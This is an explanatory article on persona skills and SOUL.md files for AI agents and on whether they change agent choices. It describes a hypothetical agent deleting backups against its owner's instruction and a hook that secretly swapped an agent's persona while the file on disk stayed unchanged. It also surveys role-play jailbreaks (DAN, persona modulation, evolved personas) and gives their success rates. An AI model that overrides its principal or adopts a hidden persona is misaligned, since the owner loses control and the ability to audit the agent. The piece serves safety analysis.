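# Persona-framed extensions and the goals of AI agents

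## What is a persona-framed extension, and how does it reach the model?

A persona-framed extension is a third-party add-on that instructs an AI agent to act, think or decide like a particular character or person, such as a famous founder or a colleague who has just left the company. Many of these add-ons are short text files that anyone can write or install. They can clearly change how an agent sounds, but it is much less clear whether they also change what the agent chooses to do, and whether it still obeys the person it works for.

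An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or email. An ordinary program, the *runtime*, sends the model text and gets text back. When the reply contains a request to run a command, the runtime runs the command, appends the result and sends everything to the model again. The *context* is all the text the model receives at a given step. It normally begins with a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions that the user often never sees.

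An agent's *principals* are the parties whose instructions it should act on: the developer of the model, the operator who deploys it, and the user. An *extension* is anything a third party wrote that someone installs into an agent, such as a skill, a plugin, a tool server or a configuration file. An extension's author is not a principal, but a principal put the author's text in the agent's context, so the text's authority is less clear than that of a web page the agent happens to read.

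Two kinds of attack come up often in this area. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker gets a model to treat text from a source without authority as an instruction. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. A persona can be used in either attack, but someone who installs a pirate voice for fun is attempting neither.

### Skills made from people

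A *skill* is a folder built around an instruction file called SKILL.md. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have adopted it, that marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills, and that the major marketplaces don't require a security review.

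One account places skills third in a line of mechanisms for extending language models. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI ran in 2023 and 2024, limited the model to a fixed list of remote operations. The Model Context Protocol of November 2024 set a common way to connect models to tools, still through operations with defined parameters. Skills use written instructions instead, which can include directions such as "think the way this person thinks" that are hard to express as an operation with parameters. A *persona skill* packages the style, views and decision rules of a person or character as an installable instruction file.

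COLLEAGUE.SKILL is a widely shared tool for generating persona skills. Its developer Zhou Tianyi, an engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it on a whim in under four hours, according to the South China Morning Post. It was meant to preserve the know-how of a colleague who quits. According to the paper *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the user supplies chat logs, emails, documents and screenshots, and gets back a skill with two tracks. The capability track holds working methods and rules of judgment, such as checking authentication and input validation before lesser matters in a code review. The behaviour track, in a file named persona.md, holds habits of expression and rules for dealing with people. The user can run the tracks together or separately, and can correct the result in plain words ("he would not say that").

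On 28 May 2026, Zhou and colleagues counted about 18,500 stars for the project on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 215 skills from 165 contributors in its public gallery. Starring a project is closer to bookmarking it than to using it, and they treat the star totals in the gallery as a sign of distribution, not of quality or effect on tasks. They write that a generated skill is "not open-ended impersonation", and they do not claim that it faithfully models anyone.

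*Distilling Persons into Agents*, by davidlxu, surveys six person-as-skill projects and divides them into two families. Skills of people the user knows combine a store of memories with a persona, while skills of public figures try to capture how the person reasons. Much of the second family comes from a developer who publishes as alchaincyf. This developer's generator, Nuwa, takes a name as input and sends six sub-agents to research the person in parallel. The resulting file contains mental models, decision heuristics, a profile of the person's style and a list of things the person refuses to do. Nuwa includes a mental model only if it appears in several domains of the person's life, predicts behaviour on new problems, and is not something every intelligent person believes.

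alchaincyf launched Nuwa with the line "Not role-play. Mental model extraction," but the files fit that description only in part. Nuwa's instructions, as copied in Open Skill Index's *nuwa-skill*, tell the agent to ask the user what the new skill is for, and role-play is one of the options. The same developer's Musk skill, which Claude Marketplaces' *Elon Musk Perspective* (2026) lists with 4,600 installs, opens with a notice that this is not Musk himself, followed by role-play rules. Once the skill is active, the agent should answer directly as Musk in the first person, give one disclaimer, and stay in character until the user asks it to stop. *Nuwa 女娲*, a security review on the skill marketplace ClawHub, flagged the generator as suspicious and listed this first-person impersonation of living people among its concerns.

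Other authors keep to the distinction. In skills.sh's *elon musk*, the author writes that Claude, Anthropic's model, is "NOT role-playing" and should introduce its answers with phrases like "Using Musk's framework". The Musk entry in the "mimeographs" collection, skills.sh's *elon-musk* (2026), likewise sets out principles and a way of reasoning. The mimeo experiments concern skills of this sort and belong with the evidence on ordinary personas.

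"Speak as" and "decide as" are thus separate instructions, and a skill can contain either or both. When a skill's makers deny that it is role-play, a cautious user should be more worried about the agent's priorities. An agent that only changes how it speaks would make the same choices as before, while a skill that works as advertised deliberately changes which considerations the agent puts first. The advertising shows that the makers wanted to change more than the agent's voice, but it isn't evidence that they succeeded.

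### From file to context

The text of an extension reaches the model in stages.

1. When a session starts, the runtime assembles the system prompt. If the product uses a *persona file*, a file that describes who the agent is, the runtime pastes its text in at this point.
2. The runtime adds the name and description of every installed skill. The specification of the format, Agent Skills, budgets about 100 tokens for each (a token is a word or a piece of one). These lines are present in every session, whatever the task.
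3. The user sets a task. If the model judges that one of the descriptions fits, it requests that skill's SKILL.md. In many products the user can also call a skill by name.
4. The body of SKILL.md enters the context. The specification recommends keeping it under 5,000 tokens, which is still several pages.
5. Where the body refers to scripts or reference files, the model opens those as it needs them.

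The design saves space, since an agent with a hundred skills carries only a hundred short descriptions. Whoever writes a skill also writes its trigger. Cost analysis is listed as one of the Musk skill's uses, so an agent with the skill installed could open it because a user asked about a bill, even if the user hadn't mentioned Musk or wanted a founder's opinion.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp or Discord, follows this scheme closely. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the skill list gives the location of each SKILL.md, and the model opens the file with its ordinary file-reading tool. Each entry also includes a fingerprint of the file's content, and the prompt instructs the model to reread the skill whenever the fingerprint changes. So if a skill is updated between two turns, the model can receive the new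 text on the next one. Li and colleagues point to a related weakness in the format, which is that the user approves a skill once and the approval persists.

### SOUL.md and the soul-evil hook

OpenClaw's persona file is called SOUL.md. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, which runs several of these agents, compares the file to a constitution. The starter version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, has the heading "Who You Are". Much of it is about manner, telling the agent to skip the pleasantries, have opinions and be concise. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises users to keep the file for voice, stance and style, and to put operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md.

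The format doesn't enforce that division. SOUL.md is plain text, and by default the runtime accepts up to 20,000 characters of it. Even the template goes beyond manner. One of its headings, "Be resourceful before asking", is a rule about when to consult the user. The guide also offers a prompt that an agent can use to rewrite its own SOUL.md. One step is to delete every rule that sounds corporate, which could remove a safeguard such as "Get approval before deleting data".

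Both the user and the agent can change SOUL.md. The template ends with an invitation for the agent to update the file and a request to tell the user about any change. This is relevant to the 2026 case of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a software maintainer. Third parties also offer skills that edit SOUL.md. ClawHub's *Agent Soul System*, a review of one such skill, advises treating edits to the file "like changes to agent policy", with backups and the user's approval. ClawHub's *Openclaw Soul* (2026) reviews a self-evolution framework that, once installed, makes lasting changes to an agent's behaviour, memory and permissions.

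For a time, OpenClaw shipped with a tool for swapping the agent's persona through a *hook*, a piece of code that the runtime executes at a set moment. Clawdbot's *SOUL Evil Hook*, from January 2026, when the project was still called Clawdbot, documents a hook that replaced the text of SOUL.md with that of a second file, SOUL_EVIL.md. The swap took place in memory, just before the runtime assembled the system prompt. It could happen at random or during a daily window; the sample settings combine a one-in-ten chance per run with a fifteen-minute window every evening at nine. The hook never changed the files on disk, so a user who opened SOUL.md to check the agent's persona would have seen the normal one. The hook was off by default and needed a SOUL_EVIL.md file to work.

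OpenClaw no longer ships the hook. In February, OpenClaw (2026) listed its removal among the security fixes in version 2026.2.12, and it is not among the five hooks in OpenClaw's *Bundled hooks*. Hooks can still act at the same stage, however, and OpenClaw's account of the system prompt gives swapping SOUL.md for an alternate persona as an example. A user who wants the old behaviour, or an attacker who can install code, would now have to supply the hook.

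Like OpenClaw, the Nous Research agent Hermes gives persona text a prominent place. It puts the content of SOUL.md in the first slot of the system prompt, with no framing words around it. Hermes first scans the file for patterns typical of prompt injection. Such a scan can look for hidden commands, but it is less clear what it would look for in a sincere description of a reckless character.

### One stream of text

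The model receives all of these pieces as a single sequence of tokens. Nous Research's *prompt assembly* describes how Hermes combines identity, project files, the skills index and stored memories into one system prompt. The conversation and tool results follow it.

The sequence a chat model receives does contain markers that show where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins. Developers train models to rank sources of instruction by these markers, though how reliably models do so has to be tested by experiment. A marker identifies the slot in which a text arrived, but not who wrote it. A SOUL.md that the user copied from a stranger can sit in the same slot as the operator's own rules. The body of an OpenClaw skill arrives as the result of reading a file, as does a log or a customer's letter.

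Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database program will store a customer's name without executing it, even if the name looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and Li and colleagues count this missing boundary between data and instructions among the most severe structural weaknesses of skills. The usual advice against prompt injection, to treat outside text as information and ignore any instructions in it, does not work for skills, because a skill consists of instructions and an agent that ignored them all could not use it.

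Some limits work regardless of what the model reads. OpenClaw's developers call the safety text in their system prompt "advisory, not enforcement", and refer operators who want hard limits to tool permissions, approval steps and sandboxes. Where no such limit applies, a user's instruction and a stranger's character sketch both reach the model as English text, perhaps a few thousand tokens apart, and only the model's training determines which one it follows.

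### Four grades of effect

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to cut the shop's cloud bill and not to delete anything without asking. The account contains some oversized servers, a test environment that nobody has opened since spring, two years of backups and a standby copy of the customer database. The owner has also installed a skill with the instruction to make decisions like a ruthless cost-cutting founder.

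The skill is invented, but it closely resembles the Musk skill, which teaches a five-step procedure. The second step is deletion, right after questioning whether a requirement should exist at all. In the skill's sample dialogue, a user asks how to lower the costs of a software product, and "Musk" replies that the user should start by deleting features, after which half the demand for infrastructure will disappear. That advice concerns product features, but an agent with access to a cloud account can also delete backups.

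A persona could affect the agent's work on the shop's bill in four ways.

| Grade | What the persona alters | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Voice change | Wording and tone, while the choices stay the same | The agent shrinks the same servers and asks about the same backups as it would have anyway, in clipped and impatient sentences |
| Willingness change | How fully the agent does the task, or whether it does it at all | The agent hunts for waste in every corner of the account where it would have stopped at the obvious items, or it skips the small items as beneath a founder's notice |
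| Priority shift | Which trade-offs the agent makes where the user gave no instruction | The agent switches off the standby database, which deletes nothing but leaves the shop without a fallback |
| Override | Whether the agent obeys a principal: it follows the extension against something a principal has said | The agent deletes the old backups without asking |

The grades measure how far the agent departs from what its principals asked for, not how much damage it does. Deleting an empty disk without asking is an override, even though it may do the owner no harm. Switching off the standby database is only a priority shift, but it could ruin the shop when the main database fails.

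The line between priority shift and override can also be hard to draw. An agent might shorten the retention period for backups from two years to thirty days. It has issued no delete command, but the cloud provider's software will erase the older copies overnight. This counts as an override because the owner plainly wanted a say before anything disappeared, even if the agent obeyed the most literal reading of its instructions. In a subtler case, the agent does ask, but it presents three hundred deletions in one message and remarks that a serious operator would approve them all. This is a priority shift because the owner still decides on every deletion, but the persona has changed how the agent weighs the owner's informed consent against the savings.

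Attributing any of this to the persona requires a comparison, because agents sometimes delete things unasked without a founder persona, and the same agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task. The natural baseline is the same model on the same account without the skill, over many runs. The evidence for any effect beyond voice is in the commands the agent issued and the state of the account afterwards, since a change of tone can make identical choices look bolder. An equally useful comparison is a skill with the same decision rules but no character. If "prefer deletion to resizing" changes the agent's behavior as much as the founder skill does, the effect comes from the rule rather than the persona.

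The author's intentions are separate from the grade of effect. An *honest* author wants the skill to do what its description promises and has thought about where it should stop, and may write, for instance, that the founder advises and the user decides. A *careless* author also means no harm, but copies the character's habits without considering how an agent with access to a live account would act on them. For example, real founders boast of never asking permission, so the author includes that line because it is in character. A *hostile* author wants the agent to do something its principals would refuse, and uses the character as cover. A saboteur who wants the shop's backups deleted could write a founder who hates paying for storage, so that deleting them seems in character.

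Careless and hostile authors can therefore write exactly the same sentence, and neither the agent nor the owner can always tell the motive from the text. The motive also does not determine the result. A hostile skill may only change the agent's tone if the model follows the owner's instruction, while a careless one may cause the agent to lose the backups.

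## Why does describing a character change what a model does?

There are two main explanations for why describing a character changes a model's behaviour. One is that a language model has learned to imitate many characters, and the description changes which of them it imitates. The other is that the model remains the same assistant throughout and treats the description as a vague instruction. The difference matters when the owner of the online shop has said not to delete anything without asking. An assistant can still weigh the vague description against that explicit instruction, but a model imitating a ruthless founder would follow the owner's instruction only to the extent that such a founder would.

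### Many characters and one assistant

Developers build a chat model in two phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. In *post-training*, developers adjust it, largely by rewarding good answers, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant.

Predicting text well requires some grasp of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. On their account, post-training picks out and refines one of these simulated characters rather than replacing them with something new. This character, the Assistant, is the one users mostly interact with.

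Formally, the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence that makes versions of the Assistant that would have given the rewarded answer more probable and other versions less so. The result is still a distribution over characters, so information in the context, such as a persona skill, can shift it again.

Much of the evidence comes from training experiments. A model trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm humans. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century and said the United States had 38 states. These results make sense if training a model on an answer makes it more like the sort of person who would give that answer. This account also explains why the first effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it on request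 doesn't suggest malice.

In the LessWrong comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader argued that the theory could also have explained a model that stayed well-meaning after training on insecure code, since most people who write such code are careless rather than malicious. The reader asked for surprising predictions made in advance. A co-author replied that the insecure code looked egregious, and that a null result in the bird experiment would have been hard to present as support. The reader conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away.

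Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle and a very harmful request. Although it was writing the user's words, it chose the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the pretrained version of the model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. One reading is that the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes in other voices. If so, a founder played by such a model would keep some of the Assistant's scruples, and the model would change less than the founder's description suggests.

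### The mixture in numbers

A short formula captures the idea:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(y | x, c), summed over all characters c

Here x is everything in the context, y is a possible action and c is a character. The formula weights each character's chance of doing y by how strongly the context points to that character, then adds up the results.

Suppose the shop's agent could delete the old backups without asking, although the owner has told it not to. For simplicity, suppose there are only two characters: a careful assistant who would do this 1% of the time, and a ruthless founder who would do it 40% of the time. Without the skill, the founder has a weight of 2%, so the chance that the agent deletes the backups without asking is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40, or about 1.8%.

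The skill adds paragraphs about the founder to the context. Suppose each paragraph is seven times as likely to occur in a context where the founder is acting as in one where the assistant is. By Bayes' rule, each paragraph multiplies the odds of founder to assistant by seven. The odds start at 1 to 49, so two paragraphs make them even.

| Paragraphs about the founder | Weight of the founder | Chance of an unasked deletion |
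|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 98% | 39.2% |

None of these paragraphs needs to mention backups. The skill's author can also change the formula's other term, what the founder does once selected. If a line such as "the founder advises and the user decides" cuts the founder's chance of deletion from 40% to 5%, the overall chance at even weights falls from 20.5% to 3%, even though the founder is as prominent as before.

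This is a severe simplification. A real model doesn't contain a list of characters, it can blend them, and nobody can simply read off their weights. The formula also holds for any model, because any distribution of outputs can be split into components. It explains something only if the components are stable characters and persona text works mainly by changing their weights.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model's output as a similar mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. They proved that if the ill-behaved component has any weight at all and differs enough from the rest, some prompt will make it dominate the output. In the example above, if training cut the founder's initial weight from 2% to 0.02%, the skill would need only two or three more paragraphs to reach even odds. *PICLe* (2024) uses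 a similar mixture to choose the examples that best bring out a target persona.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the idea to a quantitative test. They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured how often the model's next answer matched. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

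log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where b is the persona's initial standing, N is the number of example answers and m is the strength of a direct intervention on the model's internal state. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Evidence accumulates more slowly than in the table, since each further example adds less than the one before, but the resulting curve has the same S shape: little change at first, then a rapid shift, then a plateau. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98.

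The fit is impressive, but the task was narrow. The model answered yes or no, and the context contained example answers instead of a description. A persona skill usually describes its character and may include only a few sample dialogues. If the result also applies to persona skills, adding a paragraph to one could change the model's behavior very little or a great deal, depending on where the model already is on the curve.

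### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can look for a *direction* in these numbers, a pattern of increases and decreases that goes along with a trait. They can then *steer* the model by adding that pattern to its activations as it runs, and see whether the trait appears.

In Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found such directions for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up by comparing a model's activations under opposite descriptions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the method to pretrained models, describes a character named Alex who wants others to suffer in one description and is devoted to their wellbeing in the other. Each trait has five such pairs, with twenty questions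 to draw out the difference.

Marks and colleagues summarise the 2025 findings that steering a model along a persona vector causes the corresponding behaviour, and that system prompts, examples in the context and training data can all strengthen or weaken the same vector. A persona prompt can therefore change an internal quantity that drives what the model does as well as how it writes. But each vector represents a single trait, while a skill usually describes a whole character.

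In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of another model. Under each prompt, the model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model removed the answers in which the model didn't play the role. The team averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, or two vectors if the model played the role fully in some answers and only partly in others. They computed another vector for the model's default behaviour.

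They then looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant. This direction was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end of it, but near the middle of the other directions. The team defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles.

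Steering models along the axis changed their behaviour. When a system prompt cast Qwen as an economist and a user asked where it came from, it still named Alibaba's Tongyi Lab as its developer. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The axis also seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers applied it to pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, steering toward the assistant end produced more descriptions of therapists and consultants and fewer of people with a religious purpose. This fits the claim that post-training selects from characters the model already had.

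Role prompts move a model along the axis, and so do ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to fifteen turns. When the user asked for help with coding or writing, the models stayed close to the assistant persona. They drifted away in conversations resembling therapy, in philosophical conversations about the nature of AI, and when asked to write in a particular authorial voice. A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position.

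This could be mildly reassuring for the shop, because cutting a cloud bill is a bounded technical task, the kind that kept the models close to the assistant character. But the models in those conversations had no persona prompt, while an agent with a founder skill has the founder's description in its context at every step after loading it.

Distance from the assistant made harmful answers more likely but didn't determine them. The team gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful one. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmfulness also depended on which character the model took on when it left the assistant's region. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

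### Keeping the model near the assistant

If harmful answers come from drifting too far along the axis, one could stop the model from going there. Lu and colleagues did this with *activation capping*, which changes the activations h at a layer by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie toward the assistant end, and τ is a minimum. If the measurement falls below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it back up to τ. Otherwise, it changes nothing. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of values from their role-play data, which was close to the assistant's own average. They applied the rule to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80. They didn't report capping results for Gemma.

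Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to obtain them. It didn't lower performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved a score. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings after trying many on these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new ones. None of the three models they tested was a frontier model or one that reasons at length before answering.

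In one conversation, the user told Qwen to act as a broker of insider-trading information. Without capping, Qwen took the role and gave unethical advice. With capping, it still took the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested lawful alternatives. So a model can keep a character's voice without adopting all of the character's conduct. However, capping requires access to the model's activations, so a shop owner who rents a model from a company couldn't apply it.

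### The same persona by two routes

Researchers can give a model a persona by describing it in a prompt or by steering the model's activations. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods and found that their effects often differ. If a persona were a single thing inside the model, the effects should be similar.

They built 24 personas and a neutral baseline from the "Big Five" traits of personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For the first route, they wrote system prompts of about fifty words, with descriptions such as "You are a person who is careless, disorganized, inefficient, negligent, impulsive, sloppy", and asked the model to express these traits consistently. For the second, they derived a direction for each trait from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences and added the relevant directions together.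 They then gave the models about 380 harmful requests on subjects from medicine to cybersecurity and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for some of the personas on two of the models.

| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B, prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, steering | Gemma-3-27B, prompt | Gemma-3-27B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% | 42.0% | 9.5% |
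| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| Psychopathy | 27.6% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 10.5% |
| Calm authority | 14.7% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Conscientious cooperator | 3.7% | 81.8% | 12.3% | 11.5% |
| Average of all 24 | 17.3% | 61.8% | 31.6% | 10.8% |

On Llama, the conscientious cooperator was among the safest personas when a prompt described it and the most dangerous when steering produced it. Greater strength alone doesn't explain the difference, because the cooperator still gave unsafe answers 81.8% of the time when steering made the persona only as clear in harmless conversations as the prompts did. The researchers partly attribute this to Llama's internal direction for conscientiousness, which points slightly away from the direction that produces refusals. Steering toward conscientiousness therefore also weakened refusal, while the word "organized" in a prompt did not.

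The evidence is weaker for the wider claim that steering reverses the safety ranking. Across all the personas on Llama, the correlation between the two rankings was only −0.37, which could be chance (p = 0.074), and there was no inversion on Gemma. Steering also raised the share of unsafe answers above 40% for 22 of the 24 personas on Llama, so steering this small model may cause much of the damage, whichever persona is used. Only one of the two reasoning models in the study showed the same reversal for the cooperator.

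These findings are in tension with the view of Bigelow and colleagues that prompts and steering shift the same underlying belief, but the two can be reconciled. Bigelow and colleagues measured whether the model showed the intended persona, while Li, Yang and colleagues measured a side effect, the loss of refusals. Two interventions can make a model equally conscientious in conversation and still differ in their other effects. In the layers most relevant to safety, prompting and steering produced activations that had little in common.

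A skill is text, so the prompt columns are the relevant ones, and the steered cooperator's results don't apply to a SKILL.md that describes a kind character. Prompted personas mostly behaved as their descriptions suggest. Careless and psychopathic personas ranked near the top, and agreeable ones near the bottom. The rankings were similar across the four standard models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96, so a test on one model gives some information about the others.

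But even among the prompts, a persona that sounded safe could produce many unsafe answers. The "calm authority" is conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism. On Gemma it gave unsafe answers 47.8% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the conscientious cooperator and 14.5% for low neuroticism alone. The larger of two Qwen models showed the same pattern, at 43.5%, compared with 6.8% and 6.0%. Reading the description is thus a reasonable way to catch obviously reckless personas, but clearing one as safe requires a test on the model that will use it, with the persona supplied in the way the product will supply it.

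### Or is a persona only a vague instruction?

The rival explanation is that the assistant treats "Decide like a ruthless founder" as shorthand for "cut costs, move quickly and don't fuss", and follows it as it would any other request. In the shop example, the founder's weight would stay at 2%, but the assistant, following the skill, might now make unrequested deletions 20% of the time. The total would be 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.40, or 20.4%. Selecting the founder gave 20.5%, so nobody could tell the two explanations apart by counting deletions.

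The two explanations differ more on choices that the persona text doesn't mention. An instruction to take risks should affect risky decisions but not matters of taste, whereas a whole character has tastes too. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tests this by giving a model a persona with a high or low appetite for risk and asking it to make two choices: which sales region to take on, and which colour of phone case to use. The sales choice is needed to show whether the model follows the persona at all, since a model that ignored it would also leave the colour unchanged. In the shop example, one could check whether a skill that only discusses costs also makes the agent curt with customers. Even if it did, the agent might still be an assistant that read a vague instruction too broadly.

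Another approach is to remove the instructions. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) uses biographies that contain no commands about the output, so a model can respond to them only by inferring how such a person would behave. *Story Imprinting* (2026) goes further by training models on stories. The resulting assistants behaved like whichever story character was more assistant-like, even on the first turn of a conversation. This is hard to explain as obedience, because they were never told to imitate anyone. However, this is evidence about training, whereas a skill works through the context.

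Conflicts between a persona and a precise rule should also be informative, because a vague instruction ought to give way to a precise one. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a model that had to write a text-matching pattern under a strict formatting rule. Without a persona, it returned only the pattern. As an analyst, it added a professional explanation, and the commas in the explanation broke the rule. The analyst persona apparently outweighed the explicit rule, but this is a single illustrative case, and a longer answer is more likely to contain a comma.

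The two explanations may apply to different personas. When Lu and colleagues assigned roles such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically adopted them while still identifying as an AI, which looks like an assistant following an instruction. In other cases the models took on the role completely and stopped mentioning that they were an AI. The Musk skill's instruction to answer in the first person and stay in character pushes toward complete role-play, whereas "using Musk's framework" lets the model keep answering as an assistant. On this view, the wording could matter even if the decision rules were identical.

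A more direct experiment would use capping to hold an agent's activations near the assistant end of the axis while it uses the founder skill, then check which effects remain. If the agent still talks like a founder but goes back to asking before it deletes, the deletions probably depended on the model moving away from the assistant persona. If it keeps deleting without asking, it was more likely following the skill as an instruction. The experiment would need a control, because the assistant end of the axis partly encodes harmlessness, and capping might make any agent more cautious. Repeating the experiment with the founder's rules but without the founder character would show how much of the effect was general caution.

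## What do role-play jailbreaks show about personas and safety training?

Role-play jailbreaks show that a persona can change what a model does as well as how it sounds. Users have got models to write things that developers had trained them to refuse by describing a suitable character. These jailbreaks work much less well on recent frontier models. They also differ from persona skills because the user of a jailbreak wants the forbidden answer, while the shop owner doesn't want the backups deleted.

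### From DAN to automated personas

The best-known role-play jailbreak is DAN, short for "do anything now". Users told ChatGPT, in several different ways, to play a character called DAN who didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how DAN and its successors spread, using 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. DAN and its close variants were the earliest large family of jailbreaks, first appearing in the data in January 2023. Later families added other techniques, such as a pretend developer mode, a fictional world, or a second character who always contradicted the first.

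The team tried 55 of the jailbreak prompts on six models, with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, answered 69% of the time on average and 99.8% of the time with the most effective prompts. It also answered 41% of the time without a jailbreak, because it often didn't refuse questions on topics such as political lobbying and legal advice.

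After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreak prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%, so the new safeguard apparently depended on specific wording. Shen and colleagues also found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for role-playing games. A marketplace that tried to screen persona skills by their meaning would probably also struggle to tell jailbreaks from ordinary role-play.

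*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated way to write jailbreak personas. The team estimated that writing an effective persona by hand took between one and four hours. In their method, *persona modulation*, the attacker picks a harmful category, such as disinformation, and a related question. An assistant model then proposes characters who would gladly give a harmful answer, and writes prompts that tell the target model to play each one. For each of 43 categories, the team used five characters, three prompts per character and three answers per prompt, for a total of 1,935 answers from each target model. GPT-4 wrote all the prompts, and the team reused them unchanged on the other two target models.

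| Model | Harmful answers without a persona | Harmful answers with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

GPT-4 also judged the answers. In a check against human labels, it missed about a third of the harmful answers, so the true rates were probably higher.

These models are long out of date, but the study is still relevant to persona skills because some of its questions were harmless in themselves. In one example, the user asks about the roles of men and women in society, and GPT-4, speaking as its persona, replies that women belong in the home. The model had no reason to refuse the question, but the persona changed how it answered. The attack was most effective at promoting xenophobia (96%), disinformation (83%) and sexism (81%), where the harm often lies in the opinions the character voices. This resembles a priority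 shift more than an override, and it needs no ill will from the user, who may just be asking an open question, like the shop owner who wants to cut the cloud bill.

### Evolved personas

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for personas that would weaken refusals whatever the request, whereas persona modulation fits the character to the harmful request. They took 35 characters from novels and films, removed the names and backstories, and improved the descriptions with a genetic algorithm. In each of 40 rounds, a model merged five pairs of descriptions and rewrote, expanded or shortened five others. The algorithm then kept the 35 descriptions under which the target model refused the fewest of 200 harmful requests.

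The team tested the best persona for each model on 520 new requests, both alone and combined with a persuasion attack, which rewrites a harmful request to give it a legitimate-sounding reason.

| Model | Attack | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 98.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evolved persona | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Persuasion | 59.8% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Both | 0.8% | 68.1% |
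| GPT-4o | None | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | Evolved persona | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | Persuasion | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | Both | 0.8% | 71.2% |

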